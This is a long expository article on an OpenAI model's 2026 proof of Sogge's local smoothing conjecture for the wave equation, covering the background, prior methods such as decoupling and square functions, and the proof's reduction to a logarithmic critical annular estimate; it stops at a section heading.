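# OpenAI's Proof of Sogge's Local Smoothing Conjecture in All Dimensions

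## What the local smoothing conjecture says about waves

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, bounds how strongly waves can concentrate on average over time. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and released it with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

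The conjecture belongs to harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks functions into pure oscillations and studies how they recombine. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, a guide to the argument for other analysts, that specialists long regarded it as one of the hardest and most important problems in the field. A wave spread over a wide region can converge on a small one and become very tall there, much as a lens concentrates light. As 张 (2026) explained in a news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so a wave is far less focused at a typical moment than at the worst one. The conjecture expresses this as an exact inequality for solutions of the wave equation.

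### Waves and their frequencies

For sound in a room, let u(x, t) stand for the air pressure at the point x and time t, relative to its resting value. The wave equation is

∂²u/∂t² = Δu, where Δu = ∂²u/∂x₁² + … + ∂²u/∂xₙ².

Here n is the number of space dimensions, and Δ is the Laplacian. *Waves and incidences*, Yung's introduction for general readers, explains the Laplacian as the difference between a function's average over small circles and its value at their center. The pressure therefore accelerates upward where it is lower than in its immediate surroundings. In one dimension, the chain rule shows that any profile g(x − t) solves the equation, because both second derivatives equal g″(x − t). The profile moves at speed 1 without changing shape. In two or more dimensions, waves can also spread out and converge, which raises the question of focusing.

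A sum of two solutions is again a solution, so complicated waves can be built from simple ones. The simplest is cos(x·ξ − t|ξ|). The frequency ξ is a list of n numbers, x·ξ is the sum x₁ξ₁ + … + xₙξₙ, and |ξ| is the length of ξ. This function solves the wave equation because differentiating it twice in time and applying the Laplacian both multiply it by −|ξ|². Its crests are flat, move in the direction of ξ at speed 1, and lie 2π/|ξ| apart, so a high frequency means a short wavelength. Analysts use "a wave of frequency R" to mean a sum of such oscillations whose frequencies lie in a frequency annulus, where every ξ has length comparable to a large number R.

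The Fourier transform measures how much of each oscillation a function f contains. With e^(ix·ξ) as shorthand for cos(x·ξ) + i sin(x·ξ), the transform and the formula that rebuilds f from it are

f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ix·ξ) dx and f(x) = (2π)^(−n) ∫ f̂(ξ) e^(ix·ξ) dξ.

A Fourier multiplier is an operation that multiplies f̂(ξ) by a chosen function of ξ and then rebuilds a function from the result, much as a stereo's equalizer turns some pitches up and others down. For example, differentiating in x₁ multiplies f̂(ξ) by iξ₁, and applying −Δ multiplies it by |ξ|². The square root √−Δ is therefore defined as the operator that multiplies f̂(ξ) by |ξ|.

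After a Fourier transform in x, the wave equation separates into one ordinary differential equation for each frequency. The amplitude a(t) at frequency ξ satisfies a″ = −|ξ|²a, the equation of a pendulum with small swings, and its solutions are combinations of e^(it|ξ|) and e^(−it|ξ|). The half-wave propagator uses only one of the two:

e^(−it√−Δ) f(x) = (2π)^(−n) ∫ e^(i(x·ξ − t|ξ|)) f̂(ξ) dξ.

It takes the data f at time 0 to the state of the wave at time t. Every solution of the wave equation is a sum of two half-waves, one for each sign in the exponent. *Sharp local smoothing estimates for Fourier integral operators* (Beltran, Hickman and Sogge, 2018) gives the formulas for computing the half-waves' data from the initial pressure and its initial rate of change. Complex conjugation exchanges the two signs, so a bound for one half-wave also holds for the other. Wang uses the minus sign throughout.

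### Measuring how concentrated a wave is

The L^p norm of a function is

‖f‖_p = (∫ |f(x)|^p dx)^(1/p).

The L^p norm gives more weight to high peaks as p increases. If f has height h on a region of volume V and vanishes elsewhere, its norm is h·V^(1/p). A function of height 1 on volume 1 therefore has norm 1 for every p. A function of height 10 on volume 1/100 also has norm 1 when p = 2, but its norm is about 3.2 when p = 4 and approaches 10 as p increases further.

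The half-wave propagator multiplies each f̂(ξ) by a complex number of absolute value 1, and by Plancherel's theorem the L² norm depends only on |f̂(ξ)|. The L² norm of a half-wave therefore never changes, which is a form of conservation of energy. If the wave gathers into a smaller region, it must become taller, and its L^p norm for p > 2 must increase.

The maximum size of that increase depends on the frequency, and analysts express this dependence in derivatives. Differentiating cos(Rx) produces a factor of R, and in general each derivative multiplies the size of a function of frequency R by about R. The Sobolev norm with s derivatives, where s need not be an integer, is ‖(1 − Δ)^(s/2) f‖_p. Here (1 − Δ)^(s/2) is the operator with Fourier multiplier (1 + |ξ|²)^(s/2). For data of frequency R, this norm is about R^s times the ordinary L^p norm, so an estimate with a loss of s derivatives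 means that a wave of frequency R grows by at most a factor of order R^s.

### A wave that converges to a point

If a small explosion raises the pressure in a ball of radius 1/R, a single spherical front of thickness about 1/R travels outward and weakens as it expands. Time enters the wave equation only through a second derivative, so the same motion run backwards is also a solution, in which the front travels inward and strengthens as it contracts. Yung works through this example in three dimensions, and the same calculation applies in n dimensions.

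The reversed wave has frequency R and starts with height 1 on a shell of thickness 1/R around the unit sphere. It moves inward at speed 1, and at time 1 it occupies a ball of radius 1/R. Leaving out constants such as 4π, the shell has volume 1/R and the ball has volume R^(−n). If A is the height of the wave in the ball, conservation of the L² norm requires

A² · R^(−n) = 1² · R^(−1), hence A = R^((n−1)/2).

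Counting wave packets gives the same height. A wave packet is a piece of a wave that travels in nearly one direction and stays inside a thin tube. At frequency R the tube must be at least about R^(−1/2) wide, because a wave from a narrower source spreads out instead of forming a beam. Covering the unit sphere takes about R^((n−1)/2) discs of that width, so the shell consists of about R^((n−1)/2) packets of height 1. They reach the center at the same moment with their crests aligned, so their heights add up to about R^((n−1)/2).

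The L^p norms follow from the rule h·V^(1/p). At the start the norm is R^(−1/p). At the focus it is R^((n−1)/2) · R^(−n/p). The ratio of the second to the first is

R^((n−1)/2 − n/p + 1/p) = R^((n−1)(1/2 − 1/p)).

Any estimate at a single fixed time therefore must lose at least (n−1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. J. C. Peral proved in 1980 that losing this many is also enough for 2 ≤ p < ∞, so no wave in n dimensions grows by more than the converging shell does, up to a constant. Miyachi proved the same result independently. In one dimension the loss is zero, as expected, because the profiles move without changing shape.

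When n = 3, p = 4 and R = 1000, the wave becomes 1000 times taller, while the volume it occupies shrinks from about 10^(−3) to about 10^(−9). Its L⁴ norm grows from 0.18 to 5.6, a factor of about 32. This factor is R^(1/2), so the loss is half a derivative.

### What an average over time saves

The focus does not last. The wave moves at speed 1 and the ball has radius 1/R, so the peak is gone after a time of about 1/R. Suppose, then, that one measures the wave over a whole interval of time, by the space-time norm

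(∫₁² ∫ |u(x, t)|^p dx dt)^(1/p).

To place the focus in the middle of the interval, start the shell on a sphere of radius 3/2 instead of radius 1, which changes no power of R. The peak now contributes to the integral only for a time 1/R. After the p-th root this brings in a factor R^(−1/p), and the contribution of the peak to the growth factor becomes

R^((n−1)(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/p) = R^((n−1)/2 − n/p).

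Averaging over time reduces the loss by 1/p of a derivative. For n = 3 and p = 4, the loss falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so at R = 1000 the growth factor falls from about 32 to about 5.6.

A longer wave can hold its peak for the whole interval. Suppose about R concentric shells fill the region between the spheres of radius 1 and radius 2. They reach the center one after another from time 1 to time 2, so the peak lasts R times as long as before. But the initial data also occupy R times the volume, so both integrals of |u|^p increase by the same factor. The growth is therefore still R^((n−1)/2 − n/p), with the same saving of 1/p.

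Beltran and colleagues use the term "local smoothing" for the extra gain in regularity from averaging over a bounded stretch of time. Not every family of operators of this general type has this gain. Their standard counterexample is the Radon transform in the plane, which integrates a function along lines. Averaging over its parameter gives no better bound than fixing a single value. The wave equation differs in its curvature. The points (ξ, |ξ|) form a cone that bends in every direction except along the straight rays through its tip.

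### The exact statement

For the converging shell these are calculations. Sogge conjectured that the same saving holds for every wave, and this is what OpenAI's model proved. In Wang's formulation, let n ≥ 2, let 2 ≤ p < ∞, and let ε be any positive number. Set

s = max(0, (n−1)/2 − n/p) + ε.

Then there is a constant C, which depends on n, p and ε, such that

(∫₁² ∫ |e^(−it√−Δ) f(x)|^p dx dt)^(1/p) ≤ C ‖(1 − Δ)^(s/2) f‖_p

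for every Schwartz function f on n-dimensional space. Schwartz functions are smooth functions that decay, together with all their derivatives, faster than any power of the distance from the origin. They are convenient because every integral in the formula converges, and the restriction to them is harmless, because C does not depend on f. For p = 2 one may take ε = 0, by conservation of the L² norm.

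Two simple waves show that the power of R cannot be lowered. For large p, the converging shell grows by R^((n−1)/2 − n/p). For small p, (n−1)/2 − n/p is negative, but the exponent in the bound cannot be, because a single wave packet crosses the region with its height and volume nearly unchanged and so keeps its norm. By the theorem, no wave grows by a larger power of R than these two examples require, apart from the ε.

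Sogge came to the question through a problem about averages of functions over circles. At high frequency, the Fourier transform of a circle of radius t oscillates like e^(it|ξ|) and e^(−it|ξ|), the two factors in the half-wave propagators. A bound on waves over a range of times therefore gives information about averages over circles with a range of radii.

### The critical exponent

The two entries in the maximum are equal when (n−1)/2 = n/p, which gives the critical exponent p_c = 2n/(n−1). It equals 4 in the plane and 3 in space, and it approaches 2 as the dimension increases.

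The critical exponent p_c is the largest p at which the time-averaged loss is arbitrarily small. At p_c, the fixed-time loss (n−1)(1/2 − 1/p) equals 1/p, which is the most that averaging over time can remove. Below p_c, the loss is smaller than 1/p, and averaging removes all of it except the ε. Above p_c, the loss is larger than 1/p, so a positive amount remains after averaging.

The converging shell shows why the change happens there. At a time τ before or after the focus, the wave occupies a shell of radius τ and thickness 1/R, whose volume is about τ^(n−1)/R. By conservation of the L² norm its height is τ^(−(n−1)/2), which agrees with the size that Wang obtains from the Fourier integral. Relative to its value at the start, the integral of |u|^p over space is therefore

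τ^(−a), where a = (n−1)(p/2 − 1).

Averaging over time means integrating this power of τ from 1/R up to about 1/2. If a < 1, the integral stays below a fixed number as R grows, and nearly all of it comes from the long periods when the wave is out of focus. If a > 1, the integral is about R^(a−1), and almost all of it comes from the brief peak. The borderline case a = 1 corresponds to p = 2n/(n−1). There every doubling of τ contributes equally, so the total grows like log R, which is slower than any positive power of R.

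The table lists the loss of derivatives, and the growth factor at R = 1000, for several dimensions and exponents. It leaves out constants and the ε.

| Dimension n | Exponent p | Loss at one fixed time | Loss averaged over times 1 to 2 | Growth at one fixed time | Averaged growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (critical) | 1/4 | 0 | 5.6 | about 1 |
| 3 | 3 (critical) | 1/3 | 0 | 10 | about 1 |
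| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 100 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 178 | 32 |

In three dimensions with p = 3, a wave of frequency 1000 can grow tenfold in L³ norm at the worst moment but hardly grows on average over time. *L^p–L^q local smoothing estimates for the wave equation* (2022) identifies p_c as the exponent where the conjecture is strongest. The bound at p_c and easier bounds at p = 2 and very large p give all the others by interpolation, a standard technique that uses bounds at two exponents to derive bounds at the exponents between them.

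### Why one example does not prove the theorem

By Peral's estimate, the converging shell is the worst wave at a single moment. Another wave might be worse on average over time if it reaches a lower peak but stays near it longer, and the theorem has to cover every such wave.

Yung describes a candidate in three dimensions. Many parallel wave packets, one behind another, form a wave train that fills a long thin cylinder of width R^(−1/2). Many such trains occupy cylinders that do not meet at time 0 and travel in different directions toward a common region, where they cross at all times between 1 and 2. A result from incidence geometry, the study of how lines and tubes can intersect, makes it possible to choose the cylinders so that they later fill a volume smaller than their initial volume by a factor K of about log R.

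When the same energy occupies a volume K times smaller, the typical height is √K times larger. The integral of |u|³ then increases by a factor of K^(3/2)/K = √K, and the L³ norm by a factor of K^(1/6). At R = 1000, the logarithm is about 7 and the norm grows by a factor of only about 1.4, but this growth persists at every time from 1 to 2, so averaging over time does not reduce it. The example is consistent with the theorem, since the ε allows powers of log R, but it shows that the ε is necessary in this case.

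If the tubes could overlap much more, with K as large as R^c for some fixed c > 0, the L³ norm would grow by R^(c/6) throughout the interval, and the conjecture would be false at the critical exponent in three dimensions. Any proof of the conjecture must therefore rule out such arrangements, which means answering a difficult geometric question about thin tubes. This is one reason why Yung, writing before October 2026, considered the conjecture so hard.

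The height of overlapping waves also depends on how they interfere. If two waves have heights a and b at a point, the square of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. Reversing the sign of the second wave changes 2ab to −2ab, so when a = b = 1 the square is either 4 or 0. When n = 3 and R = 1000, the converging shell contains about 1000 wave packets. Their combined height is about 1000 if their crests align, but typically about √1000, or 32, if their signs are random. The lower figure comes from Khinchin's inequality, which Tao (2000) applies to overlapping packets of this kind in *From rotating needles to stability of waves*.

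The positions of the tubes therefore do not determine the size of the wave. The packets may cancel at time 0, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality small, and reinforce one another later, which makes the left-hand side large. Tao made the same point about the closely related Bochner–Riesz problem, where estimates for overlapping tubes are important but do not account for the cancellation between packets. That requires other tools, and the ones known at the time were imperfect.

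## What had been proved before October 2026, and by which methods

The conjecture comes from Sogge's *Propagation of singularities and maximal functions in the plane* (1991), a paper on circular averages. For a function f on the plane, the circular maximal function assigns to each point x the largest average of |f| over any circle centered at x. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that for every p > 2 the L^p norm of this maximal function is at most a constant times that of f. Elias Stein had already proved the counterpart for spheres in n ≥ 3 dimensions when p > n/(n−1), and had shown that the bound fails when p ≤ n/(n−1). In the plane, where n = 2, this failure rules out p = 2, the exponent at which Plancherel's theorem is most useful.

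Counting powers of R shows how circles lead to waves. At frequency R, averaging over a circle of radius t between 1 and 2 amounts to applying the two half-wave propagators and multiplying by R^(−1/2). By Peral's estimate, a half-wave in the plane grows by at most R^(1/2−1/p) at any one time. Taking the largest value over all radii costs another factor R^(1/p), because a function of t with frequency R may stay near its peak for a time of only 1/R. The exponents cancel:

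−1/2 + (1/2 − 1/p) + 1/p = 0.

The bound is therefore the same at every frequency, so its sum over R = 2, 4, 8, … diverges. If averaging over time saves any positive amount σ of a derivative, the bound improves to R^(−σ) and the sum converges. Mockenhaupt, Seeger and Sogge discovered this proof of Bourgain's theorem, and Beltran and colleagues present it. Sogge had worked in the other direction, using Bourgain's argument to show that averaging over time saves something at p = 4 in the plane. The conjectured saving there is almost 1/4, but the argument gave no useful value for it.

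Schlag (1996) used geometry and combinatorics to prove sharp bounds for the L^q norm of the circular maximal function in terms of the L^p norm of f. He noted that these bounds would also follow from Sogge's full conjecture.

### Cutting a wave into packets

Nearly all work on the conjecture before 2026 began by dividing the wave by direction. For a wave u with frequencies in the annulus |ξ| ≈ R, this means cutting the annulus into about N = R^((n−1)/2) sectors θ of angle R^(−1/2). Here f_θ denotes the part of the initial data with frequencies in θ, and u_θ denotes the wave that starts from f_θ.

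This angle is the largest at which each piece moves without changing shape. If e is the central direction of θ, the part of ξ perpendicular to e has length at most about R · R^(−1/2) = R^(1/2), so by Pythagoras' theorem |ξ| differs from e·ξ by at most a constant. For times up to 2, the phase x·ξ − t|ξ| then differs from (x − te)·ξ by a bounded amount, and u_θ(x, t) is roughly f_θ(x − te). Each u_θ is a sum of wave packets, each filling a plank in space-time with length 1 along a light ray, thickness 1/R in one direction, and width R^(−1/2) in the other n−1.

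The individual pieces are easy to control. For 2 ≤ p ≤ ∞,

(Σ ‖u_θ‖_p^p)^(1/p) ≤ C ‖f‖_p.

At p = 2 this follows from conservation of energy, since the sectors hardly overlap. At p = ∞ it holds because each u_θ is a weighted average of f, with weights of bounded total size. Interpolating between these two cases gives the result for 2 < p < ∞.

The hard part is to bound the sum of the pieces. The triangle inequality and Hölder's inequality give

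‖u‖_p ≤ N^(1−1/p) (Σ ‖u_θ‖_p^p)^(1/p),

which allows for all N pieces having their crests aligned everywhere. In the plane with p = 6 and R = 1000, this permits growth by a factor of about 18, while the conjecture permits about 3. Any improvement has to use the fact that waves in different directions cannot stay aligned.

### Decoupling and induction on scales

In 2000, Thomas Wolff introduced what analysts now call a decoupling inequality:

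‖u‖_p ≤ C_ε R^((n−1)/2 − n/p + ε) (Σ ‖u_θ‖_p^p)^(1/p).

Combined with the bound for the individual pieces, this estimate gives the full saving of almost 1/p at the same p. Wolff proved the estimate in the plane for p > 74.

The main tool was induction on scales, which relies on a symmetry of the cone. A linear change of space-time coordinates stretches a sector of angle K^(−1/2) to the whole cone, and turns the problem at frequency R into the same problem at frequency R/K. Suppose that cutting the cone into sectors of angle K^(−1/2) costs the right power of K and an extra constant factor C. Rescale each sector and cut again. After log R / log K rounds the sectors have angle R^(−1/2), and the extra factors have multiplied to

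C^(log R / log K) = R^(log C / log K).

With C = 10 and K = 10^10, this is R^0.1. A larger K makes the exponent arbitrarily small, provided that C grows more slowly than every positive power of K. This is where the ε in these theorems comes from. Induction only carries an estimate from one scale to others, so each proof also needs new information about how packets overlap.

Wolff obtained that information from the geometry of circles. A point (x, t) of space-time corresponds to the circle with center x and radius t, and two points lie on a common light ray exactly when one circle touches the other from the inside. Bounding the number of packets that meet in many places therefore amounts to counting tangencies.

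In 2002, Łaba and Wolff, in *A local smoothing estimate in higher dimensions*, extended the method to n ≥ 3, for p greater than the smaller of 2 + 8/(n−3) and 2 + 32/(3n−7). In three dimensions only the second bound applies, which gives p > 18. The geometry was simpler than in the plane because a fairly short lemma on points and planks replaced the bounds on tangencies. They used induction on the exponent. If an estimate holds with an excess factor R^α, then applying it once at frequency √R and once at a slightly lower frequency proves it at frequency R, with any excess exponent above (1 − ε₀/4)α for a small fixed ε₀. The estimate holds trivially when α is very large, and repeating this step brings α as close to zero as desired.

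Łaba and Wolff wrote that they had preferred simplicity to efficiency, and others soon lowered the exponents. Garrigós and Seeger (2007), in *On plate decompositions of cone multipliers*, used a theorem of Wolff's on products of two waves with separated directions to reach p > 190/3 in the plane and p > 15 in three dimensions. With Wilhelm Schlag, they later lowered these bounds to p > 20 and p > 9.

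Bourgain and Demeter (2014), in *The proof of the ℓ² Decoupling Conjecture*, found the sharp range. Their inequality for the cone is

‖u‖_p ≤ C_ε R^ε (Σ ‖u_θ‖_p²)^(1/2) for 2 ≤ p ≤ 2(n+1)/(n−1),

with a further power of R for larger p. Hölder's inequality converts it into Wolff's form, and local smoothing follows with the full saving for every p ≥ 2(n+1)/(n−1). This is p ≥ 6 in the plane and p ≥ 4 in three dimensions.

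Bourgain and Demeter's proof of decoupling used the multilinear Kakeya theorem of Bennett, Carbery and Tao, which limits how much several families of tubes can overlap when each family points in a very different direction from the others. This theorem was known in every dimension, unlike the corresponding bound for a single family with all directions mixed. Bourgain and Demeter first showed that decoupling for products of waves with such separated directions is essentially as strong as ordinary decoupling. They then applied the multilinear theorem at every step of an induction on scales, because using it only once would have given a smaller range. They did this for the paraboloid and deduced the cone case in a short argument, since a thin slice of the cone is close to a paraboloid of one dimension less.

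Decoupling is also useful outside the study of wave equations. As *The Vinogradov Mean Value Theorem* (2017) recounts, Bourgain, Demeter and Guth used it in December 2015 to prove the last cases of an eighty-year-old conjecture in number theory.

### Where decoupling stops

Two test waves explain the exponent 2(n+1)/(n−1). The first is the converging shell, whose N packets meet at a point with their crests aligned. The combined norm of its pieces is about the same as the norm of its data, so the ratio of ‖u‖_p to that combined norm is R^((n−1)/2 − n/p), the growth the conjecture allows.

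In the second wave, every piece u_θ has height 1 throughout a unit ball of space-time, and the phases are random. The sum then has typical height √N. The norm of u is about √N, while the norms of the pieces combine to N^(1/p), so the ratio is

N^(1/2−1/p) = R^((n−1)/2 · (1/2−1/p)).

For p < 2(n+1)/(n−1), this is the larger of the two ratios, so no bound of u by the separate norms of its pieces can give the full saving.

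The second wave does not contradict the conjecture. Its pieces already overlap at time 0, so the data also have height about √N and the wave does not grow. The loss comes from replacing the data with the norms ‖u_θ‖_p, which do not depend on where the pieces lie relative to one another. These norms can be the same when the pieces start in separate places and overlap later, even though the data are then much smaller.

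At the critical exponent p_c, decoupling gives exactly half of the possible saving. In the plane, a wave can lose 1/4 of a derivative in L⁴ at a fixed time, and decoupling reduces this loss to 1/8. Mockenhaupt, Seeger and Sogge had obtained the same 1/8 in the early 1990s by a different method.

### Square functions and the solution in the plane

That route was the square function, (Σ|u_θ|²)^(1/2), which records at every point of space-time how much energy the pieces have there. A reverse square function estimate bounds the wave by it:

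‖u‖_p ≤ C_ε R^ε ‖(Σ|u_θ|²)^(1/2)‖_p for 2 ≤ p ≤ p_c.

For the randomly phased wave above, both sides of the estimate are about √N, so the estimate is essentially sharp in this case. By Minkowski's inequality, the estimate implies the decoupling inequality of Bourgain and Demeter in the same range of p.

To obtain local smoothing one must then bound the square function by the data. In the plane at p = 4, this means testing the integral of Σ|u_θ|² against functions g with ‖g‖₂ = 1. Since each u_θ travels along light rays, one can carry the integral back to time 0, where it becomes

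∫ Σ |f_θ(y)|² · (average of g over the plank in direction θ that starts at y) dy.

Two further results complete the argument. One bounds the largest of these averages in L², and the other, due to Antonio Córdoba, bounds the L⁴ norm of the square function of the data by the L⁴ norm of the data. Mockenhaupt, Seeger and Sogge used these results to essentially reduce the conjecture in the plane to the reverse square function estimate, but they could prove that estimate only with a loss.

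Progress at p = 4 was slow. Tao and Vargas used a theorem of Wolff to increase the saving from 1/8 to 1/8 + 1/88. Jungjin Lee reached 3/16 by using decoupling at p = 6. At p = 3, Sanghyuk Lee and Ana Vargas proved a sharp square function estimate in 2012, which implies the conjecture for that exponent in the plane.

Guth, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *A sharp square function estimate for the cone in ℝ³*, proved the reverse estimate at p = 4 and so settled the conjecture for n = 2. (This Wang is Hong Wang, not the Xiangyu Wang whose guide to OpenAI's proof the previous section introduced.) They found it easier to prove something stronger, because the square function estimate by itself does not fit well into an induction on scales. For each angle s = R^(−1/2), 2R^(−1/2), 4R^(−1/2), … up to 1, divide the cone into sectors τ of angle s. For each τ, divide space-time into boxes U with sides s², s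 and 1, the longest along the light rays of τ. Let E(U) be the average over U of Σ|u_θ|², taken over the small sectors θ inside τ. Their theorem is

∫|u|⁴ ≤ C_ε R^ε Σ_s Σ_τ Σ_U |U| · E(U)².

At the smallest angle, the boxes are single planks, and these terms account for packets that do not overlap and packets that meet at one point. At s = 1, the boxes have side 1, and the terms account for the randomly phased wave. At intermediate angles, they account for packets that crowd into a box of intermediate shape. The L⁴ norm can therefore be large only if energy is highly concentrated in boxes of at least one of these shapes. By Cauchy–Schwarz, |U| · E(U)² is at most the integral over U of (Σ|u_θ|²)². Since there are only about log R values of s, the square function estimate follows.

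The new geometric ingredient in Guth and colleagues' proof is the same inequality with the integral of g² on the left, where g = Σ|u_θ|². By Plancherel's theorem, ∫g² = ∫|ĝ|². The Fourier transform of each |u_θ|² is supported on a thin plank through the origin, and the planks for different θ overlap most near their common center. Guth and colleagues divided frequency space according to this overlap, and the contribution of each region matches the terms for one angle s. They then applied the inequality at many scales, as Bourgain and Demeter had done with the multilinear Kakeya theorem.

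### Three and more dimensions

The table shows the exponents for which analysts had proved every saving below 1/p, beside the critical exponent that the conjecture requires.

| Dimension n | Critical exponent p_c | First decoupling results, 2000–2002 | Sharp decoupling, 2014 | Best range described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | p > 74 | p ≥ 6 | p ≥ 4 |
| 3 | 3 | p > 18 | p ≥ 4 | p ≥ 10/3 |
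| 4 | 8/3 (about 2.67) | p > 8.4 | p ≥ 10/3 | p ≥ 2.87 (rounded) |

The entry for the plane in the last column is the theorem of Guth, Wang and Zhang. Wang reports that Gan, He, Li and Wu obtained the range for n = 3 with a refined form of decoupling, and that Wang adapted their approach to even dimensions. The results for n = 3 and even dimensions also hold for waves on curved spaces, where the full saving can fail near p_c, so a method that works equally well on curved spaces could not have closed the gap.

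In 2011, Heo, Nazarov and Seeger removed the ε loss in four or more dimensions for p > 2(n−1)/(n−3), showing that averaging over time saves exactly 1/p of a derivative. For n = 4 this requires p > 6, far above the critical exponent.

In three dimensions, a gap remained at p_c = 3 between the known bounds and the conjecture. For R = 1000, ignoring constants and the ε, sharp decoupling lowers the bound on growth from the fixed-time factor of 10 to an average of about 3.2. Interpolating between the result at p = 10/3 and conservation of energy lowers it to about 1.8. This last bound still grows like R^(1/12), whereas the conjecture allows no fixed positive power of R.

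The argument for the plane relies on the critical exponent p_c being 4, because |u|⁴ is the square of |u|² and Plancherel's theorem evaluates the integral of a square. In three dimensions p_c is 3, and in higher dimensions it lies strictly between 2 and 3. At these exponents |u|^p is no longer the square of a product of waves, so Plancherel's theorem can't be used in this way. The step from the square function back to the data also changes. Its test function g belongs to the dual of L^(p_c/2), which is L² in the plane but L^n in n dimensions, so this step requires an L^n bound for averages over planks.

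Attempts to prove the square function estimate had failed even for surfaces simpler than the cone. Bourgain and Demeter wrote in 2014 that they knew of no results for the conjectured estimate on paraboloids of dimension two or more, and that their methods did not seem to help.

There was also a geometric obstacle, because local smoothing at p_c in n dimensions implies the Kakeya conjecture in n dimensions, which is that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension n. The planar case had been known for decades. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the conjecture was still open in four or more dimensions.

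OpenAI's proof did not use a square function estimate to obtain local smoothing. Conversely, *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026) later deduced such an estimate from OpenAI's local smoothing theorem and a related statement in the same manuscript. The result is the reverse square function estimate at p = 3 for the cone in four-dimensional space-time, which has three spatial dimensions.

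## Reducing the conjecture to one estimate at one frequency scale

OpenAI's proof derives the whole conjecture from a single inequality, which concerns only the critical exponent p_c = 2n/(n−1) and waves of one frequency size R. Wang calls it the critical annular estimate. Let φ be a smooth function of ξ that vanishes near the origin and outside some larger ball, and let φ_R be the operator that multiplies f̂(ξ) by φ(ξ/R). This operator keeps only frequencies in an annulus |ξ| ≈ R. The estimate is that, for every R ≥ 2,

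(∫₁² ∫ |e^(−it√−Δ) φ_R f(x)|^(p_c) dx dt)^(1/p_c) ≤ C (log(2 + R))^(2/p_c) ‖f‖_(p_c),

where C depends only on n and φ.

The conjecture allows a loss of R^ε, so it also allows logarithmic losses. Since log y ≤ y for every positive y, taking y = R^δ gives log R ≤ R^δ/δ for any δ > 0. Any fixed power of log R is therefore at most a constant times R^ε, however small ε > 0 is.

In three dimensions, p_c is 3 and the logarithmic factor is (log(2 + R))^(2/3). At R = 1000 this factor is about 3.6, while R^(1/12), the best growth factor known before October 2026, is about 1.8. If constants are ignored, the logarithmic factor becomes the smaller one only when R passes about 2 × 10^11. This does not affect the conjecture, which concerns growth as R tends to infinity.

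### From a periodic box to all of space

The proof begins in a box of side 100 with opposite faces identified, so each coordinate of a frequency is a multiple of 2π/100. An annulus of size R contains only finitely many of these frequencies, about a constant times R^n. For n = 3, about 10^14 of them lie between |ξ| = 1000 and |ξ| = 2000. A wave with frequencies in the annulus is thus a finite sum of oscillations e^(i(x·ξ − t|ξ|)). Such a sum is still defined when x and t are complex, which the construction of the current requires.

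The main argument treats waves whose directions all lie in one narrow cap. The number of caps needed to cover every direction does not depend on R, so adding the estimates for the caps changes only the constant.

The estimate extends from a bounded region to all of space because waves travel at finite speed. Between times 1 and 2, the size of the wave at distance r ≥ 3 from its source is at most C_N R^(−N) (1 + r)^(−N), for any N. Wang tiles space with unit cubes Q and surrounds each with a cube 10Q with the same center and side 10. Data outside 10Q start at least 4.5 away from every point of Q, so their effect inside Q is negligible.

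The remaining data lie inside 10Q and can be copied into the periodic box. The box repeats them periodically, but every other copy starts at least 94.5 away from Q and has no appreciable effect there by time 2. Inside Q, the waves in the box and in unbounded space therefore agree up to a negligible error, so the estimate for the box applies. Cutting the data off at the edge of 10Q creates new frequencies, but φ_R acts after the cut and removes any outside the annulus.

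To combine the estimates on the cubes, one raises each to the power p_c, adds them, and takes the p_c-th root. The cubes Q do not overlap, and each point lies in 10^n of the larger cubes, so this introduces a factor of 10^(n/p_c), which is 10 in three dimensions and does not depend on R.

### Other exponents and all frequencies

Interpolation gives the estimate for the other values of p. If a linear operator has bound A at exponent p₀ and bound B at exponent p₁, the Riesz–Thorin theorem gives the bound A^(1−θ) B^θ at the exponent p with 1/p = (1−θ)/p₀ + θ/p₁, for any θ between 0 and 1.

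In three dimensions, the bound at p = 2 is a constant. At p = ∞ it is a constant times R, because the wave is a sum of about R pieces u_θ, each with maximum size at most a constant times that of the data. The following growth factors omit constants and use L for log(2 + R).

| Exponent p | Bounds combined, with their weights | Growth factor for n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | p = 2 (2/5) and p = 3 (3/5) | L^(2/5) |
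| 3 | the annular estimate alone | L^(2/3) |
| 4 | p = 3 (3/4) and p = ∞ (1/4) | R^(1/4) L^(1/2) |
| 6 | p = 3 (1/2) and p = ∞ (1/2) | R^(1/2) L^(1/3) |

In every dimension, the powers of R are exactly those in the conjecture. The power of the logarithm is (n−1)(1 − 2/p) for p below p_c and 2/p for p above p_c.

A general function f contains frequencies of every size, so the last step is to divide it into pieces f_ℓ with |ξ| ≈ 2^ℓ, for ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …, and one further piece with bounded frequencies. The piece with bounded frequencies causes no difficulty. For the others, take n = 3 and p = 3, where the conjecture measures the data with ε derivatives. That norm gives frequency 2^ℓ an extra weight of 2^(εℓ), so

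‖f_ℓ‖₃ ≤ C · 2^(−εℓ) ‖(1 − Δ)^(ε/2) f‖₃.

By the annular estimate, the wave from f_ℓ is larger than f_ℓ by at most a factor of order (1 + ℓ)^(2/3). The triangle inequality then bounds the whole wave by a constant times

Σ_ℓ 2^(−εℓ) (1 + ℓ)^(2/3) ‖(1 − Δ)^(ε/2) f‖₃.

The sum converges for every ε > 0, because the exponential factor decreases faster than the power of ℓ grows. The sum is about 80 when ε = 0.1 and about 3,600 when ε = 0.01, which illustrates why the constant in the theorem depends on ε. For other p the calculation is the same, except that when p > p_c the extra (n−1)/2 − n/p derivatives in the norm absorb the power of R.

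OpenAI's proof has an explicit power of log R in the estimate at each frequency. The ε enters only when one sums over frequencies, so it has a different origin than in an induction on scales.

### At least one logarithm is necessary

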